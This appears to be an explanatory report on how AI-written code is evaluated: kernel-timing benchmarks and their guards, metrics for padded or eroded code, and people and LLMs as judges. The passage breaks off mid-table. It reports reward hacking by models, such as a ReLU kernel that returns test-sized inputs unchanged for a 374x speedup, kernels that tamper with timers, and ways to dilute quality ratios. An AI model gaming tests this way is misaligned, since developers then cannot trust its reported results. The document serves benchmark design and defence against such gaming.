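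But a very large speedup can be genuine. One KernelBench task is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference program builds the full diagonal matrix and then does the full multiplication. The trained model's version scales each row of the other matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry, which gives the same answer 64 times as fast.

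### Three families of timing exploits

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. They had agents optimise the kernels over several rounds, and the agents in each round could use the valid solutions from the round before. The exploits they saw fall into three families.

| Family | What happens | Guards |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside the timed window | Part of the computation runs where the timer does not cover it | Wait for all work to finish before stopping the clock, watch for extra threads, and allow only one queue of GPU work |
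| Reused results | The program returns an earlier answer, or delays the work until the correctness check | Give every run new copies of the inputs, check correctness several times with random inputs, and require a fully computed output |
| Changed environment | The program alters the timing functions or calculates with less precision than the task requires | Confirm before and after the run that the timing functions are intact, and set tighter limits on numerical error |

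A language model also reads every submission's code before the code runs. Together these checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent. Reduced precision accounted for 259, altered timing functions for 134, work in unmonitored queues for 100 and reused outputs for 67.

Reduced precision is the least clear case. Many machine-learning calculations do not need full precision, and Lin and colleagues allow a kernel to use less if its results stay within tight limits. Without those 259 submissions, the rejection rate would be about 8 per cent. The rate also covers only the exploits that the checks caught, in a search that put heavy pressure on speed. The rate is good evidence that speed measurements need safeguards, but it does not show how often an ordinary request for a program leads to an exploit.

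Some guards hinder honest work. The benchmark forbids running independent calculations in several queues at once, which is a normal way to save time. Lin and colleagues accept this restriction because the large kernels they care most about usually gain little from the technique. The benchmark also relies on PyTorch's memory management, which can put kernels written without PyTorch at a disadvantage on problems that need more than half of the GPU's memory.

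### How the baseline changes the result

A speedup also depends on how slow the baseline is. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10 on logarithmic scales) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the fastest time the hardware allows. A kernel that runs ten times as fast as PyTorch can still take more than ten times the minimum time.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, published in July, measured how much the baseline matters. They tested seven models in May 2026, gave each one five attempts per problem, and kept the fastest correct kernel. They made three changes to the KernelBench procedure:

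- They switched on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline. This setting sends matrix multiplications to specialised units on the GPU, with slightly less precision. It takes one line of code. With the setting off, a kernel could look fast merely by using those units through NVIDIA's own library.
- They checked each kernel on four versions of the inputs: the original numbers, the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by −1.
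- They recorded peak memory use. Of the correct kernels by GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, 28 per cent needed more memory than PyTorch.

GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels, which had appeared faster than PyTorch, were slower on average. The other models averaged between 0.47 and 0.80. These are geometric means, so a kernel that is twice as fast cancels out one that is half as fast. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53 per cent of the problems.

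Most of the fall came from the fairer baseline. On problems that chain several operations, the new baseline alone reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs then reduced it to 0.85. The extra inputs mattered more on single operations, where they reduced the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 before the new baseline reduced it to 0.90. A slow baseline inflates the speedups of honest kernels too, so the overall drop from 1.43 to 0.88 is not by itself evidence of cheating.

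The clearest exploit involved ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The original test inputs were all positive, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5's kernel checked for the size of the test input and returned any input of that size unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374x. It failed on negative inputs. Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate because the kernel also contained a proper ReLU for inputs of any other size. The code is stronger evidence of intent than the speedup alone, but it is not conclusive.

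Other kernels failed the extra inputs because of ordinary mistakes. One calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, a well-known error that had no visible effect on the original inputs. Benchmarks should reject both kinds of kernel, but only the first kind is evidence of reward hacking.

The reference programs for three of the tasks produce only zeros, whatever the input. GPT-5.5 exploited this by returning zeros directly, and got speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. Its answers were correct, so no test of the output could have caught the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues removed the three tasks, which had raised every model's average.

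**Stricter checks can raise the average speedup.** The average covers only correct kernels. When Zhang and colleagues made the limit on numerical error ten times stricter, GPT-5.5's share of correct single-operation kernels fell from 99 to 83 per cent, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because the stricter limit had mostly removed slow kernels. A report of average speedup should therefore include the share of correct kernels, and two averages are comparable only over the same problems.

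The figure of 0.88 also does not apply to generated kernels in general. With BF16, a number format for which PyTorch uses the specialised units by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on the chained operations, though fewer of its kernels were correct (84.5 per cent, against 99). The baseline favoured the models in one respect, because it did not use PyTorch's automatic compiler. However, the models had only one round to write each kernel and saw no test results or timings.

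**The audit of fast kernels.** After both corrections, Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of 453 kernels that still seemed faster than PyTorch. The kernels came from five of the seven models. Both judges flagged six. Manual review cleared two of these because they had only fixed the dimensions of the data in advance, which is a normal way to make a kernel fast. The other four were hacks, or 0.9 per cent of the 453, although elsewhere in its appendix the paper counts all six.

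More than four kernels were probably wrong. Another 42 were flagged by only one judge, and the paper describes eight of these as incorrect simplifications whose results happened to fall within the permitted error. One of the four "hacks" looks like a plain bug. It pairs predictions with the wrong labels, but the result hardly changes because it averages about a billion random values. The audit supports the conclusion that few exploits remained, but it cannot reliably separate cheating from error.

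### What the guards catch and what they cost

Each of the main guards misses something.

| Guard | What it exposes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs for every run | Reused results | Work outside the timed window |
| A correctness check on every timed run | Work that the program skips once the usual check is over | Wrong answers within the permitted error |
| A physical speed limit | Impossible times | An exploit that stays slower than the limit |
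| Timing inside a full application | Hidden work and altered timers | Small changes in speed |

Fresh inputs need extra memory and preparation time, all outside the timed interval. If each run uses new values, not just new copies of the same values, the evaluator also has to compute a new correct answer each time. *CANN Bench*, a benchmark for Huawei's AI processors by Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), has an optional second check that generates new inputs, alters them slightly and runs the kernel again. This check roughly doubles the work of checking and is off by default. The design also includes 20 public and 80 hidden cases for each of the benchmark's 53 operations.

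By default, *CANN Bench* gives a kernel 20 of 100 points for compiling, 30 for correct results and up to 50 for speed, so a kernel that compiles but gets every answer wrong still scores 20. Lin and colleagues give an incorrect kernel zero, which is the better rule if the score is supposed to reflect useful work.

Checking every timed run takes a lot of computation because there are so many of them. Lin and colleagues time each kernel 150 times on each set of input dimensions, and most problems have 16 sets, which makes 2,400 outputs per problem. Keeping the outputs and checking a random sample after timing ends takes less computation. If a program gives a wrong answer in a tenth of its runs, a sample of 20 will include at least one wrong answer about 88 per cent of the time. If it skips the work in every timed run, one check is enough to catch it.

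**Physical limits.** No kernel can finish before the hardware has done the necessary calculations and moved the necessary data. Lin and colleagues estimate the shortest possible time as

shortest time = max(operations / operations per second, bytes / bytes per second).

An evaluator could dismiss the ReLU kernel's 374-fold speedup without reading the code, by calculating the least time the operation could take. The input has about 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each, so reading them and writing the result moves 12.9 gigabytes. The GPU in that test can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so the operation needs at least 2.7 milliseconds. For the speedup to be real, PyTorch's version would have had to take at least a second.

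A kernel that runs faster than the limit may still be legitimate, because the limit assumes that all the work is necessary, and the tasks whose output is always zero need almost none. Lin and colleagues calculate their limits from the dimensions of the data and ignore the values, so they treat a time below the limit as a reason to review both the kernel and the limit. This check also can't detect exploits that stay above the limit. If a legitimate kernel takes five times the minimum time, an exploit could take twice the minimum and still pass.

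The main drawback is that every problem and every type of hardware needs expert analysis. Lin and colleagues have automated much of this analysis. Gao and colleagues use a more detailed model of six units that work in parallel, and have to recalculate the limits when the hardware changes. But the limit stays the same when the software improves, whereas a speedup over last year's PyTorch may shrink when measured against this year's version.

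**Repeated measurement.** Honest timings also vary from run to run. During training, Li and colleagues ran each candidate and the reference program in random order for 30 minutes on a dedicated GPU, so one GPU could judge 48 candidates a day. They repeated any measurement with a speedup above 3 on a second GPU and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10 per cent. This filters out hardware noise, but an exploit that works on one GPU will usually work on another.

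### Timing inside a full application

A kernel is normally one small part of a larger program, and users notice only how long the whole program takes. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 31 tasks taken from accepted changes to PyTorch and to applications such as vLLM and SGLang, which run language models and send their answers to users. The evaluation puts each generated kernel into the original software. Where speed matters, a separate program then sends requests and measures how long the first piece of the answer and each later piece take to arrive.

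This arrangement addresses all three families of exploits. Hidden work either still delays the answer or makes it wrong. Reused results soon cause errors, because the data changes over thousands of calls. The kernel cannot access the timer, which runs in a separate process. Huang and colleagues support these claims by reasoning from the design, which is convincing, but an attempt to break the arrangement would be stronger evidence.

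Models from late 2025 and early 2026 wrote kernels that passed all the unit tests in 43.2 per cent of cases. Only 18.7 per cent also preserved the language model's accuracy and ran at least 98 per cent as fast as the human-written change. Some kernels passed every isolated test but had tiny rounding differences that accumulated over many layers and caused the language model to get more mathematics problems wrong.

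However, the rest of the application dilutes the effect of the kernel. If a kernel accounts for 5 per cent of the response time, doubling its speed shortens the response by only 2.5 per cent. A kernel that takes 40 per cent longer lengthens the response by 2 per cent, which still just meets the 98 per cent threshold. Timing inside the application is therefore a good test of whether an improvement matters to users, but it ranks kernels poorly. It is also laborious. Huang and colleagues examined about 2,000 proposed changes by hand to get the 31 tasks, built a separate environment for each, and ran the tests three times on a machine with eight GPUs.

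These tasks start from applications that people already use, so they are closer to ordinary software than isolated kernels are. ISO-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues describe briefly, goes further by testing whether coding agents can optimise real workloads in vLLM and SGLang. It emphasises the difference between what execution measures and what the programmer intended. Both benchmarks still concern AI systems, where running a few per cent faster can save a lot of money.

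An expense tracker needs a simpler test. A separate script can load 100,000 random expenses, open the monthly total, measure how long the number takes to appear on the screen, and check that it is correct. Few users would notice the difference between 20 milliseconds and 40, so the test can set a limit, say half a second, and give no credit for being faster. An app that meets the limit then can't score higher by leaving out work to save time.

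The kernel benchmark's ban on reusing results would be wrong for the tracker, because a good tracker may store each month's total and update it when an expense changes rather than add everything up again. If the script adds an expense between two timed requests, a tracker that updates its stored total passes, and one that repeats the old number fails.

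## Measuring padding in programs that work

An expense tracker can pass every hidden test and show its monthly total instantly, yet have 900 lines of code where 300 would be enough. Tests and timers cannot reveal the 600 extra lines, so an evaluator has to compare the program with a human-written solution or a description of wasteful code.

### Length against a human solution

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared repairs by AI models with human repairs on SWE-bench Verified. They took patches, which list the lines that a change adds and removes, from models that had all worked through the same simple agent. They kept only the patches that passed the tests. From both the model's patch and the human one they deleted new files, files in other languages and changes to tests. Then they calculated

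length ratio = characters in the model's patch / characters in the human patch.

Deleting new files is sensible because agents often leave behind scripts they wrote to reproduce a bug. But it also hides some padding, since an unnecessary module in its own file is not counted.

The models' patches were consistently longer than the human ones. For every model, more than 15 per cent of the successful patches were over one and a half times as long. The length ratio had little to do with how many problems a model solved, and it was higher for models released more recently, so the extra length does not seem to shrink as models improve.

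Both of these measures give long patches more weight than short ones. If one patch is twice as long as the human repair and another is half as long, their average ratio is 1.25, even though the two differences are proportionally equal. The share of patches above 1.5 times the human length is reported without the share below two thirds of it. Reporting both would show whether models write longer patches or only vary more in length. The ratio may also be higher on new problems, which models can't have memorised. OpenAI found that models could reproduce some of this benchmark's original repairs, and a copied repair has a ratio of 1.

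To find out why some successful patches were longer than their human counterparts, Wang and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, read every such patch. The extra length of a patch could have several causes.

| Cause | Share of the longer patches | How it might look in the expense tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | About 60% | A loop and three temporary variables where `sum` would do |
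| Scope creep | 50–65% | Reformatting the whole file while fixing one date |
| Overly defensive code | 20–30% | Checking an amount that an earlier function has already checked |
| Excessive documentation | 20–30% | A comment above `return total` explaining that it returns the total |
| Over-engineering | About 10% | A general reporting framework for one monthly figure |

These percentages depend on an assumption in the instructions. Wang and colleagues told both models to treat the human patch as minimal and optimal, and to give at least one cause, so neither model could answer that the extra lines handled a case the human programmer had overlooked.

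The length ratio is harder to interpret because the model's patch and the human one often appear to behave differently. In a separate analysis, both judges found some difference in behaviour for 57 per cent of the successful patches. About a fifth omitted something the human patch did, and more than a tenth made unrelated changes.

A new program, such as an expense tracker, has no human patch to compare its length with. But if two or three programmers write their own versions to validate the hidden tests, those versions also give a range of reasonable lengths. If three programmers needed 250, 310 and 420 lines, a system's 900 lines would stand out.

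### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures waste in the generated code itself, which avoids the expense of paying programmers to write every program again. ("Slop" is a colloquial word for low-quality code in large amounts.) The benchmark has 36 hand-written problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. An agent starts with an empty folder, writes a first version, and then extends its own code as new specifications arrive.

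One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. The first version has to find exact text and simple text patterns in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third finds patterns in the structure of the code, the fourth can correct what it finds, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-codes Python throughout the first version will have to rework that code for the second version and again for the fifth.

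The agent begins each checkpoint in a new conversation and keeps only its folder of files, so it has to work out from the code what it did before. Because the specification fixes the command that starts the program and the format of the output, the tests don't depend on function names. The agent sees a few examples but never the tests.

Each checkpoint has four kinds of tests: core tests for what the specification mentions or shows, tests for the remaining functionality, tests for error handling, and regression tests that repeat everything from earlier checkpoints. A checkpoint is strictly solved only if all of them pass. One mistake at the second checkpoint can therefore cause every later one to fail, so Orlanski and colleagues also report an isolated rate, which leaves out the regression tests, and a core rate.

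### Verbosity and erosion

Alongside correctness, the benchmark measures two properties of the code. The first is

verbosity = (lines that a rule flags or that duplicate other code) / LOC.

The rules are 137 patterns for wasteful code, such as a variable used only once or a loop that rebuilds an existing list. They match the code's syntax tree rather than its text. A line that several rules flag counts only once, so verbosity always lies between 0 and 1. Copying a date check into five files raises verbosity.

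The second property, erosion, concerns how the program distributes its complexity. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds one. The six-line version of `monthly_total` with a loop and an `if` therefore has a complexity of 3. Orlanski and colleagues give each function a mass,

mass = complexity × √lines,

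which is 3 × √6, or about 7.3, for `monthly_total`. The square root keeps length from outweighing complexity. Then

erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions.

High erosion means that a few tangled functions hold most of the program's decisions. In Claude Opus 4.7's solution to forge, a problem about building a tool to manage computing resources, the function `main` grew over eight checkpoints from 38 lines to 240 and from a complexity of 13 to 92, which multiplied its mass by about 18. The first version read command-line options with Python's standard tool, while the last read seven options by hand and repeated the same pair of branches for each.

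### What the agents' code looked like

Orlanski and colleagues told 15 models to solve the specification, without mentioning quality. GPT-5.5 did best on the strict measure, meeting it at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8 per cent). It passed the core tests at 66.8 per cent of checkpoints. No model solved any problem from beginning to end.

For comparison, they calculated both ratios for 473 Python projects on GitHub.

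| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, average | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Human projects, average | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Flask | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| scikit-learn | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Transformers | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the human average. As the agents continued, erosion rose in 77 per cent of their runs through a problem and verbosity rose in 75.5 per cent. Verbosity rose because of copying. Duplication grew by 96 per cent, while the density of rule violations hardly changed. *agent copy pasta*, a blog post about an earlier round of tests with 93 checkpoints, similarly describes agents as exceptionally lazy when extending a program.

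Human projects also get worse, though less often and more slowly. Verbosity rose over the history of 68 per cent of them, not far below the agents' figure, and erosion rose in 53 per cent. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that agents accumulate erosion five times as fast per step. But an agent's step is a whole new specification, while a human project's step is the interval between two sampled commits, which may contain a week's work or a year's. This makes the speeds harder to compare than the shares of projects that got worse.

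Neither ratio should be read as a grade of a project's quality. Transformers, a widely used machine-learning library, has the most duplicated code of the three projects because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Scikit-learn is a mature project, yet its erosion is well above the human average.

Orlanski and colleagues calculate both ratios whenever the agent leaves some code, even if it fails the tests, and more than 85 per cent of the checkpoints failed on the strict measure. A stub scores very well on these ratios. If the body of `monthly_total` is just `return 0`, the function has a complexity of 1 and probably breaks no rule. An evaluator should therefore publish the two ratios separately for passing programs, although with success rates this low, most passing programs would probably be small ones from early checkpoints.

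### What quality prompts changed

Orlanski and colleagues then gave three models more detailed instructions. In the "anti-slop" prompt, they told the agent to avoid things such as needless defensive checks, variables used only once, trivial wrappers and oversized functions.

| | Checkpoints solved | Verbosity | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% → 11.2% | 0.46 → 0.31 | 0.64 → 0.42 | $0.66 → $0.73 |
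| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.51 → 0.28 | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.21 | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The prompt brought GPT-5.5 close to the human average for verbosity and well below it for erosion, but the model solved 18 checkpoints instead of 29. With only one run per prompt, some of that drop may be due to chance. Another prompt, which asks for a plan before any code, lowered both ratios less but reduced the strict rate more, by an average of 3.6 percentage points compared with 2.4. The two prompts raised costs by about 12 per cent.

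With either prompt, the agents started with cleaner code, but it still deteriorated from one checkpoint to the next at about the usual rate. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, which improved over time.

These results do not carry over to every task. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and re-tested ten techniques on four models. When each model had a single attempt, instructions about quality increased the number of maintainability problems that a code analyser reported for all four models. When techniques used equal numbers of model calls, generating several programs and keeping the one that an analyser ranked highest matched or beat prompting, planning or self-correction in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, even on measures that the ranking did not use. So when a technique uses more calls and produces cleaner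 code, part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

### Newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has newer runs, but none yet of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model and effort | Checkpoints solved | Verbosity | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.158 | 0.559 | $3.87 |
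| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.229 | 0.701 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Sol, extra high | 13.3% | 0.363 | 0.754 | $2.64 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 0.391 | 0.789 | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.240 | 0.495 | $4.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.347 | 0.700 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.240 | 0.467 | $7.91 |

GPT-6 Astra at its higher setting solved 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. Its verbosity is below the human average of 0.19, so it is no longer true that every model writes more verbose code than people do. Its erosion is still far above the human average of 0.34, so low verbosity evidently does not guarantee low erosion.

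The leaderboard does not list which prompt produced each row. One GPT-5.4 row, with an erosion of 0.280, matches the paper's anti-slop run in every figure, so a low score may reflect the instructions as well as the model. The site also lists 205 distinct rules, compared with 137 in the paper, but the older models' scores are unchanged, so old and new rows may have been scored under different rules.

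### How padding lowers both ratios

Both measures are fractions, so a system can improve them by enlarging the denominator. Take a tracker with 1,000 lines, of which 320 are flagged or duplicated. Its verbosity is 0.32, the same as GPT-5.5's. Now add 600 lines that no rule flags, for example some neat report modules that nothing in the program uses:

320 / 1,000 = 0.32

320 / 1,600 = 0.20

The tracker's score is now close to that of a human-written project, but the program still contains all 320 wasteful lines, and there are 600 more lines to read. Copying one module 20 times would not work because duplicates count as verbose, but a language model can easily write 20 different ones.

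Erosion has the same weakness. Suppose the tracker has one large function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 16 × √100 = 160. Four small functions have a mass of 6 each. Then add 40 trivial functions, each with four lines and no branches, for a mass of 1 × √4 = 2 each:

160 / (160 + 24) = 0.87

160 / (160 + 24 + 80) = 0.61

The large function is as tangled as before.

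Splitting that function has an even stronger effect. It might become two functions of 50 lines each, with complexities of 8 and 9. (The sum is 17 because each function starts its own count at 1.) Neither is above 10, so erosion drops from 0.87 to zero, although the program makes the same decisions. The split helps the reader if the halves are "read the expenses" and "add them up", but if they are "first part" and "second part", the reader has to jump between two functions to follow one procedure.

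Publishing the numerators would remove the benefit of dilution, because the 320 flagged lines and the mass of 160 stay the same however much tidy code surrounds them. Raw amounts favour short programs, so the comparison should include only programs that pass the same tests. They also don't solve the problem of splitting or detect unused modules. A call trace can point to unused modules, though it may also flag code that rarely needs to run.

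### When the agent can see the measure

In the SlopCodeBench experiments, the agents had no reason to dilute either ratio. Orlanski and colleagues calculate both outside the agent's environment and never show the agent the results, and an agent that knows nothing of erosion will not write 40 trivial functions to lower it. The high scores in the paper are also evidence that nobody had optimised for these measures.

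The protection ends as soon as the score influences what the agent does, even if the agent never sees the score. A developer might try ten prompts and keep the one with the lowest verbosity, or use erosion as a reward in training. The formulas are public, and other papers, such as *Skeleton Coding* (2026), have begun to use them as measures of success. Even the anti-slop prompt weakens the protection, because it names several of the patterns that the rules detect.

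*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested the effect of giving agents such measurements. After every turn in which an agent changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to bring them under that limit. A control group received the same general advice about readable code at the same points, but no measurements. The results below are for 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems.

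| Model | Erosion with advice only | Change when measurements were added |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 |

Erosion practically disappeared. This was inevitable once the agents complied, because a program with no function above 6 also has none above 10. For Haiku, most of the reduction came from the general advice, which lowered erosion by 0.383 before any measurement.

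Chapados and colleagues then checked how much of the improvement came from splitting. In both groups, they merged each function that had only one caller back into that caller. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8 to 18 per cent of the difference in erosion remained. The rest depended on how the agents had divided the code into functions.

The agents did simplify their programs, but by much less than a fall in erosion from 0.5 to almost zero suggests. The advice was to extract coherent pieces and avoid arbitrary one-line wrappers. In a manual review of 20 of the largest reductions, 17 had divided the code into named, separately testable parts. Total branching also fell by 14 to 21 per cent for the same three models, and their code became less verbose.

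The simpler structure did not make the programs more correct. With reports on both complexity and test coverage, the four models together passed 1.7 percentage points fewer hidden tests, with a 95 per cent interval from −3.6 to +0.1. No single model showed a clear effect. However, another analysis of the same data suggests a small loss of correctness, as does counting unfinished runs as failures.

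Kadam's review describes other studies in which some models satisfied a security analyser with repairs that human reviewers rejected, and in one case deleted code received a perfect maintainability score. Kadam's own experiments show a milder form of the same problem. A loop that fed an analyser's warnings back to the model was clearly better than picking the best of several attempts only when measured by the warnings that analyser counted.

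### Why models write long code

Kadam discusses two ways training can favour longer output without anyone asking for it. No one has directly studied how either affects code quality.

One source of padding is training with a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Singhal and colleagues, whose work Kadam cites, found that the improvement in reward came largely from longer answers.

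The other arises in training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. A common method called GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. In its original form, it averages the correction over the tokens of each answer, so a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets ten times as much correction per token as a wrong answer of 1,000. Liu and colleagues, also cited by Kadam, found that this bias artificially lengthens answers, especially incorrect ones.

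The evidence does not establish that these pressures explain the 900-line tracker. The measurements cover the length of the whole answer, which can consist mostly of reasoning or explanation. Kadam knows of no study that directly measures whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. Snorkel AI's results weakly suggest otherwise, since all three models with two effort settings in the table above had lower verbosity at the higher setting. However, there are only three pairs, the prompts are unknown, and a program with a low ratio can still be long.

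Training on tests may also encourage padding. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a 900-line tracker gets the same reward as a 300-line one that passes the same tests. An extra check occasionally prevents a failure and doesn't reduce the reward, so the model has some incentive to add checks and none to remove them. Sebastian (2026) argues in *If coding is solved, what now?*, a post from the software company Earendil, that hidden tests provide a clear signal for training, whereas judging sloppiness often takes human intuition and taste. The upward trend in patch length is consistent with this explanation, but newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, and Wang and colleagues did not test the cause.

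### Extra code worth keeping

Some of the lines that look like padding do useful work. Here is a function that loads the tracker's saved expenses:

```python
def load_expenses(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return json.load(f)
    except FileNotFoundError:
        return []
```

Without the `try` and `except` lines, the tracker would crash the first time anyone started it, because no expenses file exists yet. A programmer who tested only with an existing file might think those lines are unnecessary.

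If `Exception` replaces `FileNotFoundError`, the function returns an empty list without warning when the file is damaged. The user sees no expenses, enters a new one and saves it, and the tracker overwrites a file that might have been repairable. Both versions have six lines, so measuring length can't distinguish them. A test can detect the difference by damaging the file on purpose and checking that the tracker reports the problem and leaves the file alone.

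Agents also leave out error handling that programs need. In SlopCodeBench, the pass rate on error tests fell from 80.1 per cent at the first checkpoint to 62.2 per cent at the last. A model may therefore check the same valid amount in three places and still fail to handle a missing file. Telling it to write fewer defensive checks could make it omit necessary ones. The published results for the anti-slop prompt do not show whether this happens, because they do not give the pass rate on error tests separately.

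In one experiment in Kadam's review, models repeatedly revised their own code, which can make it less secure. Adding an automatic code analyser as a check raised the rate of hidden degradation from 12.5 to 20.8 per cent, because the analyser's rules did not detect when the model removed protective code.

A better way to decide whether a block is padding is to delete it and rerun the hidden tests, including the tests for errors. If nothing fails, the block is either unnecessary or untested, and a person has to check which. This is the replacement check for stubs applied to smaller pieces of code, so it is just as slow. An evaluator could run it only on the blocks that the rules flag.

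### Doubts about measuring sloppiness

Orlanski and colleagues found almost no relationship between how eroded an agent's code was and how well the agent did at the next checkpoint. If erosion captured what makes a program hard to extend, agents should do worse after producing eroded code.

| Measure | Correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate | Correlation with its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
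| Duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

The plain line count predicts both outcomes better than erosion does. Changing the thresholds or the weighting of length made little difference. This does not show that length causes the failures, since later checkpoints have longer programs and are also harder. But erosion, the more elaborate measure, has not yet been shown to be useful for prediction. Kadam cites a similar result from a study of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, in which complexity measures added little information after controlling for size.

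Sebastian reached much the same view from practice. Of the methods tried at Earendil, the change in the number of lines was a surprisingly effective sign of sloppiness, as long as nobody optimised for it. That condition is hard to meet in a benchmark, because benchmarks are made to be optimised for. Sebastian also found verbosity and erosion promising because they separated established projects from AI-written ones quite well. But this doesn't show that they measure quality, since a particular comment style might separate the two groups too.

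Measures of structure can also give conflicting results for the same programs. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared how well two software architectures held up as agents changed them. Its estimates for SlopCodeBench's erosion measure pointed in the opposite direction from those for its own structural measures.

Chapados and colleagues expect the benefits of simple code to appear only in larger programs and over longer periods than current benchmarks cover. They propose a benchmark that would use new specifications and long sequences of change requests to measure how often later changes succeed and what resources they require. For the expense tracker, an evaluator could ask several agents or programmers to add a second currency to a 300-line version and a 900-line version that pass the same tests, then compare the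 time they need and the faults they introduce.

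## Using people and language models as judges

A judge can assess whether the code is needed, whether the program fits the request and whether somebody could maintain it. Counts and tests can detect problems of this kind only if somebody foresaw them and wrote a rule for them. For example, a 300-line expense tracker and a 900-line one may pass the same hidden tests, including the tests for errors, even though the longer one has a login screen that its only user doesn't need, or stores expenses in a way that makes a second currency hard to add. A judge can consider these problems when choosing between the two programs.

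In Kadam's experiments, feeding an analyser's warnings back to the model reduced the warnings, but a language model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower for all four code-writing models. The judge must have reacted to something the analyser does not count. The judge may still have been wrong, because judges have their own biases.

### Choosing a judge and what it sees

The judge can be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs. An LLM judge is far cheaper than a person. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) puts the cost of comparing two written answers at about 0.1 cents with one model and 1.5 cents with another. A person needs at least several minutes to open an expense tracker, enter some expenses and read the code.

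A judge can grade one program at a time or choose between two. Choosing is easier because nobody has to define what a score of 3 out of 4 means, but the result is only relative, so a program that loses the user's data can still win if the other one does too. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since ten systems make 45 pairs for every request.

Judging both usefulness and maintainability requires reading the source code and using the program. Someone reading the code can notice the same date check in five files, but may overlook that the window calls the stub instead of the working `monthly_total`. That mistake is obvious to someone using the program, because the total shows as zero, but they can't tell whether the code behind the window is 300 lines long or 900.

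### ChatDev's paired comparison

The kind of judge can change a result considerably. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4 and people compare ChatDev's programs with those of the other two systems.

| Opponent | Judge | ChatDev preferred | Opponent preferred | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | GPT-4 | 77.08% | 22.50% | 0.42% |
| GPT-Engineer | People | 90.16% | 9.18% | 0.66% |
| MetaGPT | GPT-4 | 57.08% | 37.50% | 5.42% |
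| MetaGPT | People | 88.00% | 7.92% | 4.08% |

GPT-4 preferred ChatDev to MetaGPT one and a half times as often as the reverse, while people preferred it eleven times as often. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4's percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 240, and 240 comparisons would give a margin of error of about six percentage points.

A more likely explanation is that people tried to run the programs. 88 per cent of ChatDev's programs started, compared with 41 per cent of MetaGPT's. If failures to start were independent, only ChatDev's program would start in 52 per cent of pairs, and only MetaGPT's in 5 per cent. Anyone who ran both would have an easy choice in more than half of the pairs, whereas a model that only read the code could miss a faulty import. An evaluator can check this by recording whether each program started and reporting preferences separately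 for pairs in which both did. Those preferences would be a better measure of the programs' quality.

### How padding and comments influence LLM judges

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang et al., 2025) tested whether superficial changes to a program affect an LLM judge. The test used 200 beginner-level programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem and all comments removed. Six models judged whether each solution was correct, then judged it again after changes that left its behaviour the same.

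In one experiment they added functions that the program never calls, which is padding in the strict sense. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Python programs:

| Unused functions | Length of wrong programs | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0× | 79.7% | 36.5% |
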